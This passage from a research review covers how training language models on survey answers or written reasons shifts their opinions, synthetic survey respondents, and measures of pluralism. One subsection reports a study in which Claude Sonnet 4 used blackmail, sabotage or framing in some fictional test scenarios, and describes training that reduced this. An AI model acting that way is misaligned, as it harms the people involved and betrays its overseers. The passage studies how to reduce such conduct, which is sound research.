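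The ratio between the written and survey shifts varies, however. The music copies were about as far apart in writing as the academic economics copies (0.37 and 0.40), but more than twice as far apart on OpinionQA (0.134 and 0.064). On Gemma, music produced a smaller gap than economics in writing but a larger one on the matched choices. The music answers may have been closer to survey answers, since they were short and some questions offered two choices, such as country or hip-hop. Researchers therefore can't estimate how much text training shifts survey answers just by measuring how much it shifts essays.

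### Survey shifts after ordinary training

A model's questionnaire answers can change without training on political data. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, trained four small models on eight datasets, one with political content and one without for each of four tasks, such as summarising or answering questions. The non-political data included film reviews, mathematics problems and summaries of scientific papers.

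They then gave the test to the trained and untuned models with ten prompts and various generation settings, which produced 2,693 results. Training on the neutral datasets significantly changed 26 of the 32 economic and social scores, and training on the political datasets changed 24. After training on mathematics problems, Llama 3's economic score differed from the untuned model's by 3.2 points. After training on political questions and answers, it differed by only 0.4 points, which was not significant.

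These significance tests probably overstate the certainty, since the 2,693 results come from only 36 models that took the same test repeatedly. Even so, Kamal and colleagues show that a shift on the Political Compass is weak evidence that a model has learned a political opinion. Fine-tuning of any kind may change how the model responds to the prompt or how readily it agrees with a statement.

The balanced economics copy shows the same problem. It moved 4.9 points to the right on the economic axis of the Political Compass, while the right-leaning academic copy moved 4.4. So on this test, the right-leaning slant added nothing to the effect of balanced economics. The balanced copy also moved about a third as far as the right-leaning copy on OpinionQA and two-fifths as far on the matched choices.

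Comparing copies with opposite slants gives stronger evidence. Both academic copies were trained on answers to the same 200 questions, written in the same style, yet they ended up 6 points apart on the economic axis. A general effect of fine-tuning can't easily explain that gap.

### Which direction has better evidence

Some training combines written answers with forced choices, which makes it hard to tell which of them caused a shift in survey answers. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three small models towards five American political positions, from the progressive left to the conservative right. During training, the models answered political questions in the style of politicians, filled gaps in party manifestos, ranked five statements by how well they fitted a position, and identified the subjects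 of bills in Congress.

Training separated the positions more clearly than telling an untuned model which position to take. The difference between the progressive-left and centre models on the Political Compass was 2.4 points with prompting and 7.4 with training. Neighbouring positions, such as the two on the right, remained hard to distinguish. The trained models also ranked unseen statements more in line with their positions, but they had trained on rankings, so that result doesn't show transfer from the written answers. Paschalides and colleagues did not train a model on the written answers alone, so the Political Compass result could also come partly from the ranking task.

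The evidence for transfer from text to surveys therefore comes mainly from GPT-4.1. For that model it is fairly strong, because copies with opposite slants diverged on several questionnaires written by other people, and the effect appeared with both economics and music. Gemma adds evidence from a second model family, but only on the matched choices, where the right-leaning copy moved 18 points to the right and the balanced copy moved 6.

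The best evidence for transfer from survey answers to free text comes from Dierking and colleagues. Their oppositely trained copies differed by about 70 per cent of the scale in free text, compared with 40 per cent for the economics copies in their essays. But that test was close to the training questions and didn't cover politics, and Jo's null result on political text is too weak to rule out a modest change. So for political opinions, transfer from text to surveys is better established, mainly because researchers have tested it on subjects and questionnaires far from the training data.

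None of these teams trained the same model on the same opinions as both written text and survey answers, so their results don't show whether opinions move more easily from text to surveys than from surveys to text. Transfer from text to surveys looks stronger, but differences in the amount of text, the model or the target could explain that. An economics training example was about 230 tokens long, including the question, while Jo's training measured only one token per question. GPT-4.1 is also much more capable than Jo's small Llama, and its training favoured one side, while Jo's target was the public's spread of answers.

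## Adding written reasons to opinion training

A training example can pair a survey answer with a written reason for it, called a rationale. The example then has a clear right answer, as a survey question does, and also includes some essay-like prose. Kang, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Values to Opinions*, tried an early version of this to predict the opinions of people with particular values.

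### Sorting arguments by a value profile

Their value injection method starts from a profile of ten scores, one for each of the basic values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, such as security and tradition. Scores range from 1 (the value doesn't matter to the person at all) to 6 (it matters very much). The researchers computed profiles for 54,763 people from the European Social Survey, grouped them into 100 clusters and averaged the profiles in each cluster. They also included the average profiles of 28 countries, and trained a separate copy of LLaMA-7B for each of the 128 profiles.

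The training data came from an existing collection of arguments. Each has a proposal, a stance for or against it, a reason, and labels for the values that the reason appeals to. The method uses the profile's lowest score on those values to decide whether someone with that profile would make the argument. The model learns to write the argument after "I would say" if that score is at least 3, and after "I would not say" otherwise.

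The table applies this rule to one of the paper's profiles.

| Argument | Scores on the values it appeals to | Training answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon school uniforms, because many parents can't afford them | Security 3.1 | "I would say" |
| Keep the Olympic Games, because they build friendship between nations | Benevolence 2.1, universalism 2.7 | "I would not say" |
| Adopt gender-neutral language, because it avoids giving offence | Conformity 2.9, universalism 2.7 | "I would not say" |

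The rule applies to the reason rather than the stance. Someone with this profile might want to keep the Olympics for other reasons, and the training answer doesn't show what they think of the Games.

In the second training task, the prompt contains the whole argument and a request to rate, from 1 to 6, how well it describes the model. The training answer names a value behind the argument and gives a score taken from the profile. For the school uniform argument, the security score of 3.1 becomes a 3 in 90 per cent of cases and a 4 in the rest, so the usual answer is "Because I think security is a little important to me, my answer is 3."

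### What each task taught the models

Kang and colleagues tested the two tasks separately and together. The table shows the average squared error (lower is better) after rescaling all answers from 0 to 1.

| Test | Untuned, profile in the prompt | Arguments only | Questions only | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on the ten values | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.053 | 0.034 |
| Everyday behaviour | 0.073 | 0.137 | 0.075 | 0.071 |
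| Other survey opinions | 0.137 | 0.174 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

An error of 0.034 on the values questionnaire means the scores were typically about 0.9 points off on the six-point scale, compared with 2.1 points after training on arguments only. In the test of everyday behaviour, the models agreed or disagreed with short scenarios. Training on both tasks did only slightly better there than a prompt describing the profile, and the gain was statistically significant for only two of the ten values.

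A model trained on arguments alone predicted behaviour and opinions less accurately than a model given the profile in its prompt. The researchers think the model learns less about a profile from two possible openings, "I would say" and "I would not say", than from six possible scores. The training also raises the probability of the words in rejected arguments, and only the word "not" marks those arguments as rejected.

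For the written test, the models agreed or disagreed with a proposal and then explained why. Human judges compared their arguments with the untuned model's and chose whichever fitted the profile better. The models trained on both tasks won most often. The two models trained on a single task won about equally often, but the one trained on questions lost less often.

Training on a score and a short clause about a value taught the models to write fitting arguments at least as well as training on complete arguments did. But no model was trained on the scores alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much the clause contributed.

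### Political answers with reasons

Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) also did not make this comparison in a more recent experiment, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*. They trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American survey respondents. Each model learned to write a short reason before answering a policy question. It first imitated written examples, and then reinforcement learning rewarded it when its final answer matched the person's or party's real answer.

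Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 score on unseen Swiss questions was 63.4 out of 100 after imitation and 66.9 after both stages. The score rose from 49.0 to 52.5 on the German questions but fell from 42.8 to 40.7 on the American ones. The imitation stage already included reasons, so the Swiss and German gains come from the second stage. The tests scored only the final choices, so they don't show whether the models' essays changed.

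Studies comparing training with and without reasons have had mixed results. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) describes a system for classifying values in Chinese, Indonesian and Sri Lankan data. Its developers tried adding reasons to the training answers but dropped them because overall performance did not improve. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025), however, reasons improved results on language tasks not in the training data, particularly for smaller models.

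### Two ways that reasons could help, and a rival explanation

The simplest argument for adding reasons is that they train the model on the kind of text an essay contains. Jo's loss covered one letter per question. A 40-token reason adds 40 training targets, all from prose about the subject.

A reason can also link the answer to a consideration that matters for other subjects. A model that learns to make education spending a top priority could have learned many different rules. If the training answer adds that a child's chances shouldn't depend on the parents' income, that reason also applies to school meals, student loans and inheritance tax.

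In one study, people's reasons for some of their opinions only slightly improved a language model's predictions of their other opinions. *PrimeX* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek, 2025) collected 30 survey answers from each of 858 Americans, along with explanations for nine of the answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o a person's background and some of their answers, and asked it to predict the rest. Adding the person's explanations raised accuracy from 45.2 to 48.1 per cent when they covered the same subjects as the test questions. When they covered a different subject, accuracy rose only from 39.8 to 40.2 per cent, though just three of the ten sample answers in that test had explanations. These explanations were only in the prompt, so training a model on them might have a different effect.

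The rival explanation is that a model trained on arguments only imitates them. It may repeat familiar phrases when an essay touches on a trained subject, without changing its choices elsewhere. One of Berdoz and colleagues' German models seemed to do this when asked about same-sex marriage. It wrote a sentence about equality for couples and then called for areas free of street prostitution. The researchers suspect that the word "sex" prompted the change of subject.

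### Teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour

AI companies face a similar problem when they want good behaviour to carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude at Anthropic in fictional scenarios where it could achieve a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22 per cent of cases. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, the rate was 15 per cent. When the assistant in the training scenarios also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

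The team repeated part of the comparison with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. The transcripts could still differ in length. The researchers also gave the model that wrote the responses extra instructions to get the ethical reasoning, such as to be transparent and follow established rules. These instructions may have changed more than the reasons in the responses.

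In the team's best dataset, a user described an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice, whereas in the test Claude faced the dilemma itself and could act through software tools. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, called its constitution. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. Both versions were advice in prose, so practice at writing advice can't explain the gap, though the rewriting may have changed the recommendations as well as the reasons.

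A smaller experiment shows that even an uninformative sentence can help. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes training Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asking it about other things, such as gift ideas.

| Sentence added to the training answers | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
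| None | 10.3% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |
| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |

The researchers can't explain why the neutral sentence worked so well. Other uninformative sentences gave rates as low as 21.5 per cent. If the researchers had compared only the first and last rows, they would have credited the whole increase to the stated rule.

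They also trained a model on advice that took animal suffering into account. A comparison model learned the same recommendations with ordinary practical reasons, which might include cost or convenience. On 200 new prompts, which included creative writing and role-play, the model trained on reasons about animal suffering expressed more concern for animals. This is close to the test needed for opinion training, because only the reasons differed. But the judge rated expressed concern, so a model that merely copied sentences about suffering would also score well.

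### The matched-token control

Researchers can separate the effect of a reason's content from the effect of extra text by training models on the same answers with equally long additions. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this test in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, training a Mistral model to score how natural a conversation sounded. The table averages the squared errors over their seven test sets.

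| Text added to each training score | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0179 |
| Random dictionary words | 0.0168 |
| Random words from all the explanations | 0.0154 |
| Random words from explanations of the same score | 0.0150 |
| The real explanation | 0.0124 |

Real explanations helped most, but jumbled words from explanations of the same score produced about half the improvement. The researchers suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from fitting the training scores too closely. Some of the benefit of adding reasons to survey answers could come from the same effect, although a conversation score is quite different from a political opinion.

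For opinion training, the additions to the answer "A top priority" on education spending could look like this:

| Addition | Example |
|---|---|
| Relevant reason | Good schools give poorer children chances their parents lacked |
| Irrelevant statement | Cold butter makes pastry flaky because it melts slowly |
| Shuffled reason | Chances parents good their give lacked children schools poorer |

The researcher would trim the additions to the same number of tokens, since texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The answer also needs the same weight in every version. If training averages the error over all tokens, adding a 40-token reason reduces the weight of a one-letter answer to 1/41, or about 2 per cent. A model trained with reasons could then learn the survey answers less well simply because they had less weight in training.

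Each version of the training needs two copies of the model, trained towards opposite sides, to measure how far apart their essays are. If irrelevant statements widen the gap as much as relevant reasons do, practice at writing prose is enough to explain the effect. If shuffled reasons widen it as much, the vocabulary is enough. A larger gap with relevant reasons would show that coherent arguments add something, but the model could still be copying them, so the essays should include subjects that the reasons never mention. The irrelevant statements also need checking for a hidden slant, because Graham and colleagues found that answers about musical taste can shift a model's politics.

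A variation tests the idea of shared considerations more directly. The researcher trains two models on identical answers about education, giving one reasons based on fairness to poorer children and the other reasons based on economic growth, then asks both for advice on inheritance tax. If the models learned the considerations, the first model's advice should favour the tax more than the second's. If they learned only the answers and how to write an argument, their advice should be similar.

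### Reasons that respondents never gave

Most survey data record what people chose but not why, so someone has to supply the reasons. Berdoz and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write them for the Swiss and American questions. After training, the model of one left-wing Swiss politician opposed new nuclear power stations because they might contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers consider this an unlikely argument in that debate, but it fits the model's answer, so a reader could easily take it for the politician's own.

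An invented reason can also change what the model learns. When the researchers replaced the Swiss arguments with progressive ones, the models of right-wing candidates became less accurate, even though the candidates' survey answers had not changed. Conservative arguments did the same to the models of left-wing candidates. If reasons do help opinions carry over to other subjects, a wrong reason may carry over too. Someone who wants more education spending to support economic growth could get a model that argues for redistribution.

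Model-written explanations are a poor substitute for asking people for their reasons, even when the model is trained on real explanations. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on explanations from half of their respondents and had it write explanations for the other half. The generated explanations raised prediction accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.0 points for the explanations people wrote themselves. Some political data already include real reasons. For the German parties, Berdoz and colleagues could use the Wahl-O-Mat, which publishes a comment explaining each party's answer.

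## Written answers from synthetic respondents

A synthetic respondent is a model that researchers prompt or train to answer a survey as a member of a described group would. Suh and colleagues and Cao and colleagues trained models to predict groups' answers to fixed-option questions. A pollster might hope that such a model could also write a group's answers to open-ended questions, which ask people for their opinions and reasons in their own words.

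The standard that synthetic respondents' written answers must meet depends on how the answers will be used. A researcher trying out the wording of a new question may need only answers that a respondent might plausibly type. Estimating public opinion requires a set of answers that raises the same themes as the group being studied, in the same proportions. Filling in a person's missing answer requires matching what that particular person would say.

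### Answers that read plausibly

*Polypersona* trains seven models to write survey answers in the role of a described person, such as a teacher or a healthcare worker. Its dataset has 3,568 answers from 433 of these personas to 82 questions about subjects such as health, work and finance. About 43 per cent of the questions are open-ended, and the rest ask for a rating, a yes or no, or agreement with a statement.

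The tests compare the models' answers with reference answers left out of the training data. BLEU measures what share of the model's sequences of one to four words also appear in the reference, and ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. Both run from 0 to 1. The best BLEU score was 0.090, from the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, and the best ROUGE-1 score was 0.429.

Neither score says much about opinion. Suppose the reference answer is "I think the government should spend more on schools".

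| Model's answer | Opinion | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think the government should spend less on schools" | Opposite | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "Education funding needs a big increase" | Same | 0 | 0 |

A good answer could therefore score low because it uses different words, and an answer with the wrong opinion could score high. *Polypersona* also uses a measure that compares words by meaning and context, and all seven models scored between 0.870 and 0.891 on it. But "more" and "less" occur in very similar contexts, so this measure may also miss a reversed opinion.

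The bigger problem is that the reference answers are simulated too. The scores measure how closely the models imitate another generator's answers, so they would not drop even if real teachers and healthcare workers said something quite different. The paper also gives no scores for the untuned models, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

Training on real answers can make a model sound more like people. *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* (Huang, Sepulvado and Lerner, 2025) compared about 1,000 people's answers to the question "In your own words, what does AI mean to you?" with answers from five models. The untuned models' answers differed from people's in length and variety of vocabulary. One was a paragraph about algorithms and industry. After fine-tuning on 100 of the human answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote replies such as "hype" and "Soulless software created by the devil himself". These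 are believable survey answers, but the study compared length, readability and vocabulary, not how many people held each view. The model was also trained on written answers, so the result doesn't show what it would learn from fixed-option answers alone.

### The mix of themes in a group

Researchers compare the themes of human and synthetic answers by sorting both into the same categories. Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, did this with a German survey question about the country's most important problem. They gave three models each respondent's age, gender, region, education, vocational training and preferred party, and asked for a one-sentence answer. They hand-labelled 1,500 of the models' answers and trained a classifier to sort the rest into 16 categories based on the survey's coding scheme.

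The table shows the results for November 2019. Entropy is higher when answers are spread more evenly over more categories. The distance from the human mix is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

| | People | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per answer | 2.3 | 25.7 | 43.8 | 36.4 |
| Entropy of themes | 2.93 | 2.90 | 2.56 | 2.26 |
| Distance from the human mix | | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 |

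Gemma mentioned COVID-19 in 42 per cent of its answers, although the prompt gave a date before the pandemic. Llama 2's themes were about as varied as people's, but its answers were 11 times as long. So a model's themes can be fairly close to people's even when its text doesn't look like survey answers.

The distance also doesn't always show how a model fails. In spring 2020, 92.4 per cent of Llama 2's answers were about health policy. The variety of its themes, measured by entropy, fell to 0.58, while people's was 2.02. Its distance from the human mix was 0.29, almost the same as in November, when its answers were about as varied as people's.

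Llama 2 also exaggerated differences between groups when the prompt gave only one attribute. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between party and theme was 0.16 among people, 0.35 in the model's answers when the prompt gave only party, and 0.17 when it gave all six attributes. For region, the corresponding figures were 0.06, 0.42 and 0.15.

This matters for models like those of Suh and colleagues, whose prompts also describe a group by a single attribute. The training of these models penalises exaggerated differences in the probabilities of answer letters. It is still unknown whether this correction carries over to written themes, because Ma and colleagues prompted their models without fine-tuning them.

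*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) applied one codebook to people's answers about how drone operators should handle their data. It compared respondents suspected of using a language model, because they had pasted text or admitted using one, with everyone else. The suspected model answers covered a median of four themes, while the others covered one. Of the suspected answers, 11.1 per cent asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6 per cent of the others. The suspected answers were also more alike in wording and meaning.

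These differences may not all come from the models. About nine in ten of the suspected answers came from the recruitment platform Mechanical Turk and nearly all the other answers from Prolific, so the people behind them may have differed too. But *What Would GPT Click* (2026) also found less variety in synthetic answers to follow-up questions to tests of products' user experience, with an average semantic diversity of 0.70 compared with 0.76 for human answers. The synthetic answers in this study were shorter, at 9 words compared with 13, so length alone doesn't explain why synthetic answers are less varied.

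### Matching whole respondents

A synthetic population can match the public's overall split on every question without containing anyone who resembles a real respondent. Suppose half of a group supports both higher school spending and higher taxes, and the other half opposes both. A model could generate respondents of whom half support only the spending and half support only the taxes. Each question would show the correct 50/50 split, but no synthetic respondent would hold a combination of views found in the group.

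Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem on 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They prompted six models with attributes such as age and sex, and treated each respondent's full set of answers as one point. For every real person, they found the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent. Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, is:

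Gap = *d*(human to synthetic) / *d*(human to human)

Here *d* is the 95th percentile of the distances to the nearest respondent. A gap of 1 means the synthetic population covers people as well as another human sample would.

| Source of respondents | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model that links pairs of questions | 1.04 | 1.09 |
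| Each answer drawn separately from the human shares | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| The same six, after correcting each question's shares | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

Before the correction, all six language models did worse than drawing each answer separately at random, which ignores any connection between a person's answers. The random draws and the statistical model had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same people they were tested on. Correcting the language models' shares gave them much of that advantage too, but they still fell short of the statistical model.

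Kumagae and Kaneko did not test fine-tuned models or written answers. But training a model to predict the share of a group that chose each answer, as Suh and colleagues did, treats every question separately, so the training targets don't show which answers came from the same person. A written answer often combines several opinions, such as wanting better schools without higher taxes. A model could learn how common each opinion is and still combine them in ways real people rarely do.

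### Predicting a particular person

Matching an individual is harder still. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built a synthetic respondent for each of 14,000 people in the European Social Survey and compared its answers to 15 attitude questions with the real person's. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, without fine-tuning.

| Correlation | Gemini | GPT-5-mini |
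|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and the typical answer for the profile | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Model's answer and the real person's answer | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Real people's answers correlated with the typical answer for their profile at only 0.44, so the models' answers were more typical of the profile than those of the people it described. A correlation of 0.44 is also roughly the best that any prediction from these profiles could achieve, since the typical answer is the best guess when only the profile is known. Running the same prompt again added only 12 per cent of the variation among people that the profiles left unexplained.

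Richer information can help. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes models that used interviews and surveys with each participant to reproduce that person's other survey answers, at 86 per cent of the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. That is a strong result, but people share many opinions, so a model can often be right by giving the common answer. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes a similar point about personality questionnaires, where models with a low average error often gave answers close to a guess about people in general.

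Researchers have also trained models on individuals' data. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a model called Centaur was trained on choices, rather than written opinions, from psychology experiments. The data covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and the model became better at predicting new participants.

In *PHORECAST*, Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025) showed 1,095 people public health posters, asked for ratings and for every thought that came to mind, and trained models on both the ratings and the text. Training raised a Llama model's accuracy at predicting a person's exact rating of concern from 16.6 per cent to 42.7 per cent, where random guessing would score 14.3 per cent. The model's written answers also became closer in meaning to the real ones, though the team did not expect them to match each person's wording. Because the training included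 both formats, the experiment can't show whether ratings alone would have improved the text.

### Writing first and choosing an option afterwards

Researchers can connect the two formats by letting a synthetic respondent write freely and then sorting the text into the survey's options. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting closed answers, using ten models and 32 million simulated answers. Three methods use the probabilities of the first tokens, three restrict the model to a fixed output format, and two let the model write freely and then have it classify its own text.

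The table shows four of the eight. The middle columns give the change in macro-F1 for predicting individuals' answers, compared with using first-token probabilities. The last column shows how well the answers of models with 32 to 70 billion weights agreed when the options changed order or lost their letters. A value of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | US vote, 2016 | German vote, 2017 | German vote, 2025 | US social attitudes, 2021 | Agreement |
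|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Choose one option in a fixed format | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 | 0.74 |
| State a probability for every option | +0.118 | +0.233 | +0.216 | +0.011 | 0.60 |
| Write freely, then classify | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |

The models' written answers, once classified, predicted people's closed answers nearly as well as the models' direct choices did on the vote questions, and slightly better on social attitudes. But three of the four surveys asked only about voting, where a written answer usually names a party or candidate and is easy to classify. The team also never compared the text with anything the respondents had written, so a model could name the right party but give reasons that the party's voters would not.

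### Checking 200 human and 200 synthetic answers

Suppose 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans answer a fixed-option question on education spending and then write what they think the government should do about schools. A model receives a description of each person and writes one answer for each, so there are 200 human and 200 synthetic texts. All the results below are invented.

Two people separately draft codebooks from a mix of both kinds of text, then agree on one version and code everything without knowing the source. The coders in *A Penny for Your Prompts* worked similarly. Their agreement score was 0.65 before they settled their differences, so even careful coders will disagree about some answers. Coding only each text's main theme stops longer texts from counting several times. A language model could do the coding, but *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) found that models coded open-ended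 German answers poorly unless they had trained on answers people had already coded.

| Main theme | Human Democrats | Synthetic Democrats | Human Republicans | Synthetic Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers' pay | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Poorer children's chances | 30 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Parents' choice of school | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Discipline | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Across both parties combined, the human and synthetic answers have the same theme totals (60, 40, 50 and 50). Within each party, however, their theme shares differ by 0.30, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, whereas two human samples of 100 would typically differ by about 0.09. The synthetic answers also vary too little. Two randomly drawn answers from human Democrats have different main themes 70 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for synthetic Democrats. For Republicans, the figures are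 70 and 50 per cent.

The coders then judge whether each text favours more spending, and the researcher compares their judgements with the fixed-option answers. If 170 of the 200 human texts agree with the options their writers chose, synthetic texts can't reasonably be expected to agree more than 85 per cent of the time. The researcher should also compare each synthetic text with the option the model picks for that person. High agreement between the two shows that the model is consistent across formats, even if it is wrong about the person.

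The lower limit for agreement between synthetic texts and people's chosen options depends on the group. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 40 per cent of Republicans favour more spending, both in the options they choose and in the synthetic texts. A text written for a random member of the same party would then agree with a person's chosen option 68 per cent of the time for Democrats and 52 per cent for Republicans, or 60 per cent on average. If the texts written for the matched people also agree 60 per cent of the time, the model has captured nothing about them beyond their party.

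A model that always wrote the majority view of the respondent's party would score higher, at 70 per cent, but it would erase all disagreement within each party. A model can therefore score well on individual accuracy by stereotyping, so researchers need to report that accuracy alongside the variation within groups.

Running the whole check before and after fine-tuning on fixed-option answers would show whether that training improves the model's written answers. If the distance within each party fell from 0.30 towards 0.09, the model would have learned something about what each party's supporters say in their own words, even though the fine-tuning data contained none of their written answers.

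## What an essay should say when the training target is a divided public

Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value, so they could look for a single stance in the models' text, but a divided public doesn't provide a single stance. On Pew's education question, 53.8 per cent of the public chose top priority, 34.0 per cent important but not a top priority, 8.2 per cent lower priority and 3.9 per cent no increase. Suppose a model's answer letters match this split perfectly, and a user asks it for an essay on whether the government should spend more on education.

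The model could argue for one position per essay, choosing each as often as the public does, so that about 54 of every 100 essays argue for making the increase a top priority and four argue against any increase. It could describe the public's disagreement in every essay, including how common each view is. It could always argue for the most common view. Or it could give all four positions equal space and recommend none. The training allows any of these, because it only set the probabilities of the answer letters.

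### Scoring the four kinds of essay

In Jo's data, the options have positions from 1 (top priority) to 4 (should not be done), so the public's mean is:

1 × 0.538 + 2 × 0.340 + 3 × 0.082 + 4 × 0.039 = 1.62

A judge could rate the essays on this scale and compare their mean with the public's. A distribution measure instead compares the share of essays at each position with the public's share. The table again uses half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, so 0 is a perfect match.

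Essays that don't settle on one position complicate both measures. The judge can put them in a separate category, which no survey respondent chose, or split each essay among the positions in proportion to the space it gives each one.

| What the essays do | Mean stance (public: 1.62) | Distance, with a separate category | Distance, with essays divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one position each, in proportion | 1.62 | 0 | 0 |
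| Describe the split | 1.62 if divided, 2.50 if rated as the midpoint | 1 | 0 |
| Argue the majority view | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Stay neutral | 2.50 | 1 | 0.38 |

The essays that describe the split get either the best possible distance or the worst, depending only on how the judge handles them.

These figures assume very large samples. With 100 essays, the standard error of the largest share is about 5 percentage points, so a model that matched the public exactly could easily write from 44 to 64 top-priority essays. Its measured distance from the public would typically be about 0.06.

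Matching the public's mean can hide large errors. A model that wrote 38 top-priority essays and 62 "important" ones would match the public's mean of 1.62 without ever arguing for a lower priority or against the increase. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting people's behaviour in economic games and surveys, and found a similar pattern. General-purpose models predicted the population's average better than models trained on behavioural data, but underestimated how much people differ.

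The distance can also be small when a minority view has disappeared, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) note in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. If the model replaced every essay against the increase with one for a lower priority, the distance would be only 0.039, which is less than the typical chance variation in 100 essays. Counting the essays against the increase is more informative, because a model that matched the public would write none in a sample of 100 only about 2 per cent of the time.

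### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, like the model that takes one position per essay. Under Overton pluralism, it presents all the reasonable answers, which can fit in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas a society considers acceptable at a given time. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully adopts a specified perspective, such as a political philosophy or a group's values.

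An essay that describes the split is Overton-pluralistic if it covers every reasonable position, but it is not always clear which positions are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if significant parts of the population agree with it, and they suggest setting a minimum level of support. An essay on education could leave out the view that spending should not rise if the minimum were 5 per cent, but would have to include that view if the minimum were 3 per cent.

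Wu and Bodhwani score this kind of essay with two fractions. Coverage is the share of people's positions that appear in the essay, and validity is the share of the essay's positions that people hold. An essay that presents three of the four survey positions and adds one that nobody holds would score 0.75 on both. Without the validity score, a model could raise its score by inventing views.

Neutral essays don't necessarily cover the range of viewpoints. An essay can avoid taking sides by explaining how school budgets work and leaving out the disagreement. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a moderate negative correlation between models' coverage of viewpoints and their political neutrality. The finding comes from *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 Americans. The models' average coverage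 scores were only 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1.

None of the four kinds of essay shows whether the model is steerable, because the user didn't specify a perspective. To test this, a researcher could ask for essays from the viewpoint of a particular group and compare them with that group's survey answers. Suppose 70 per cent of the group chose "top priority", and the model's essays take that position 54 per cent of the time by default and 86 per cent when the prompt names the group. Naming the group would then have moved the essays from 16 points below the survey figure to 16 points above it, because the model exaggerated the group's views.

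Ordinary assistant training already favours Overton pluralism over distributional pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short questions on controversial topics to the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, sampling five answers to each. The pretrained model mostly answered yes or no. The chat model mostly presented both sides, and its answers varied less between samples. To make such an assistant take one position per essay, survey training would have to undo its habit of presenting both sides and also teach it what share of the public holds each position.

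### Simulation, essays and advice

The distributional model is the obvious choice for simulating a population. A pollster who wants 1,000 synthetic answers about schools can't use 1,000 similar overviews of public opinion, since few respondents would write one. But the model reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and Sorensen and colleagues note that for many open questions nobody knows how common each answer is.

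A model may describe the split in a group's answers more accurately than it reproduces that split when it samples answers, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the knowledge-to-simulation gap. According to *SimBench* (2025), instruction tuning improves simulation on questions where people mostly agree and worsens it where they don't. *SimBench* measures disagreement by normalised entropy, which runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. The education question scores 0.74.

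Describing a person in the prompt may help. When models wrote book reviews in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), prompts with personas produced a broader range of topics than changing the temperature did, and the proportions of those topics were closer to those in human reviews.

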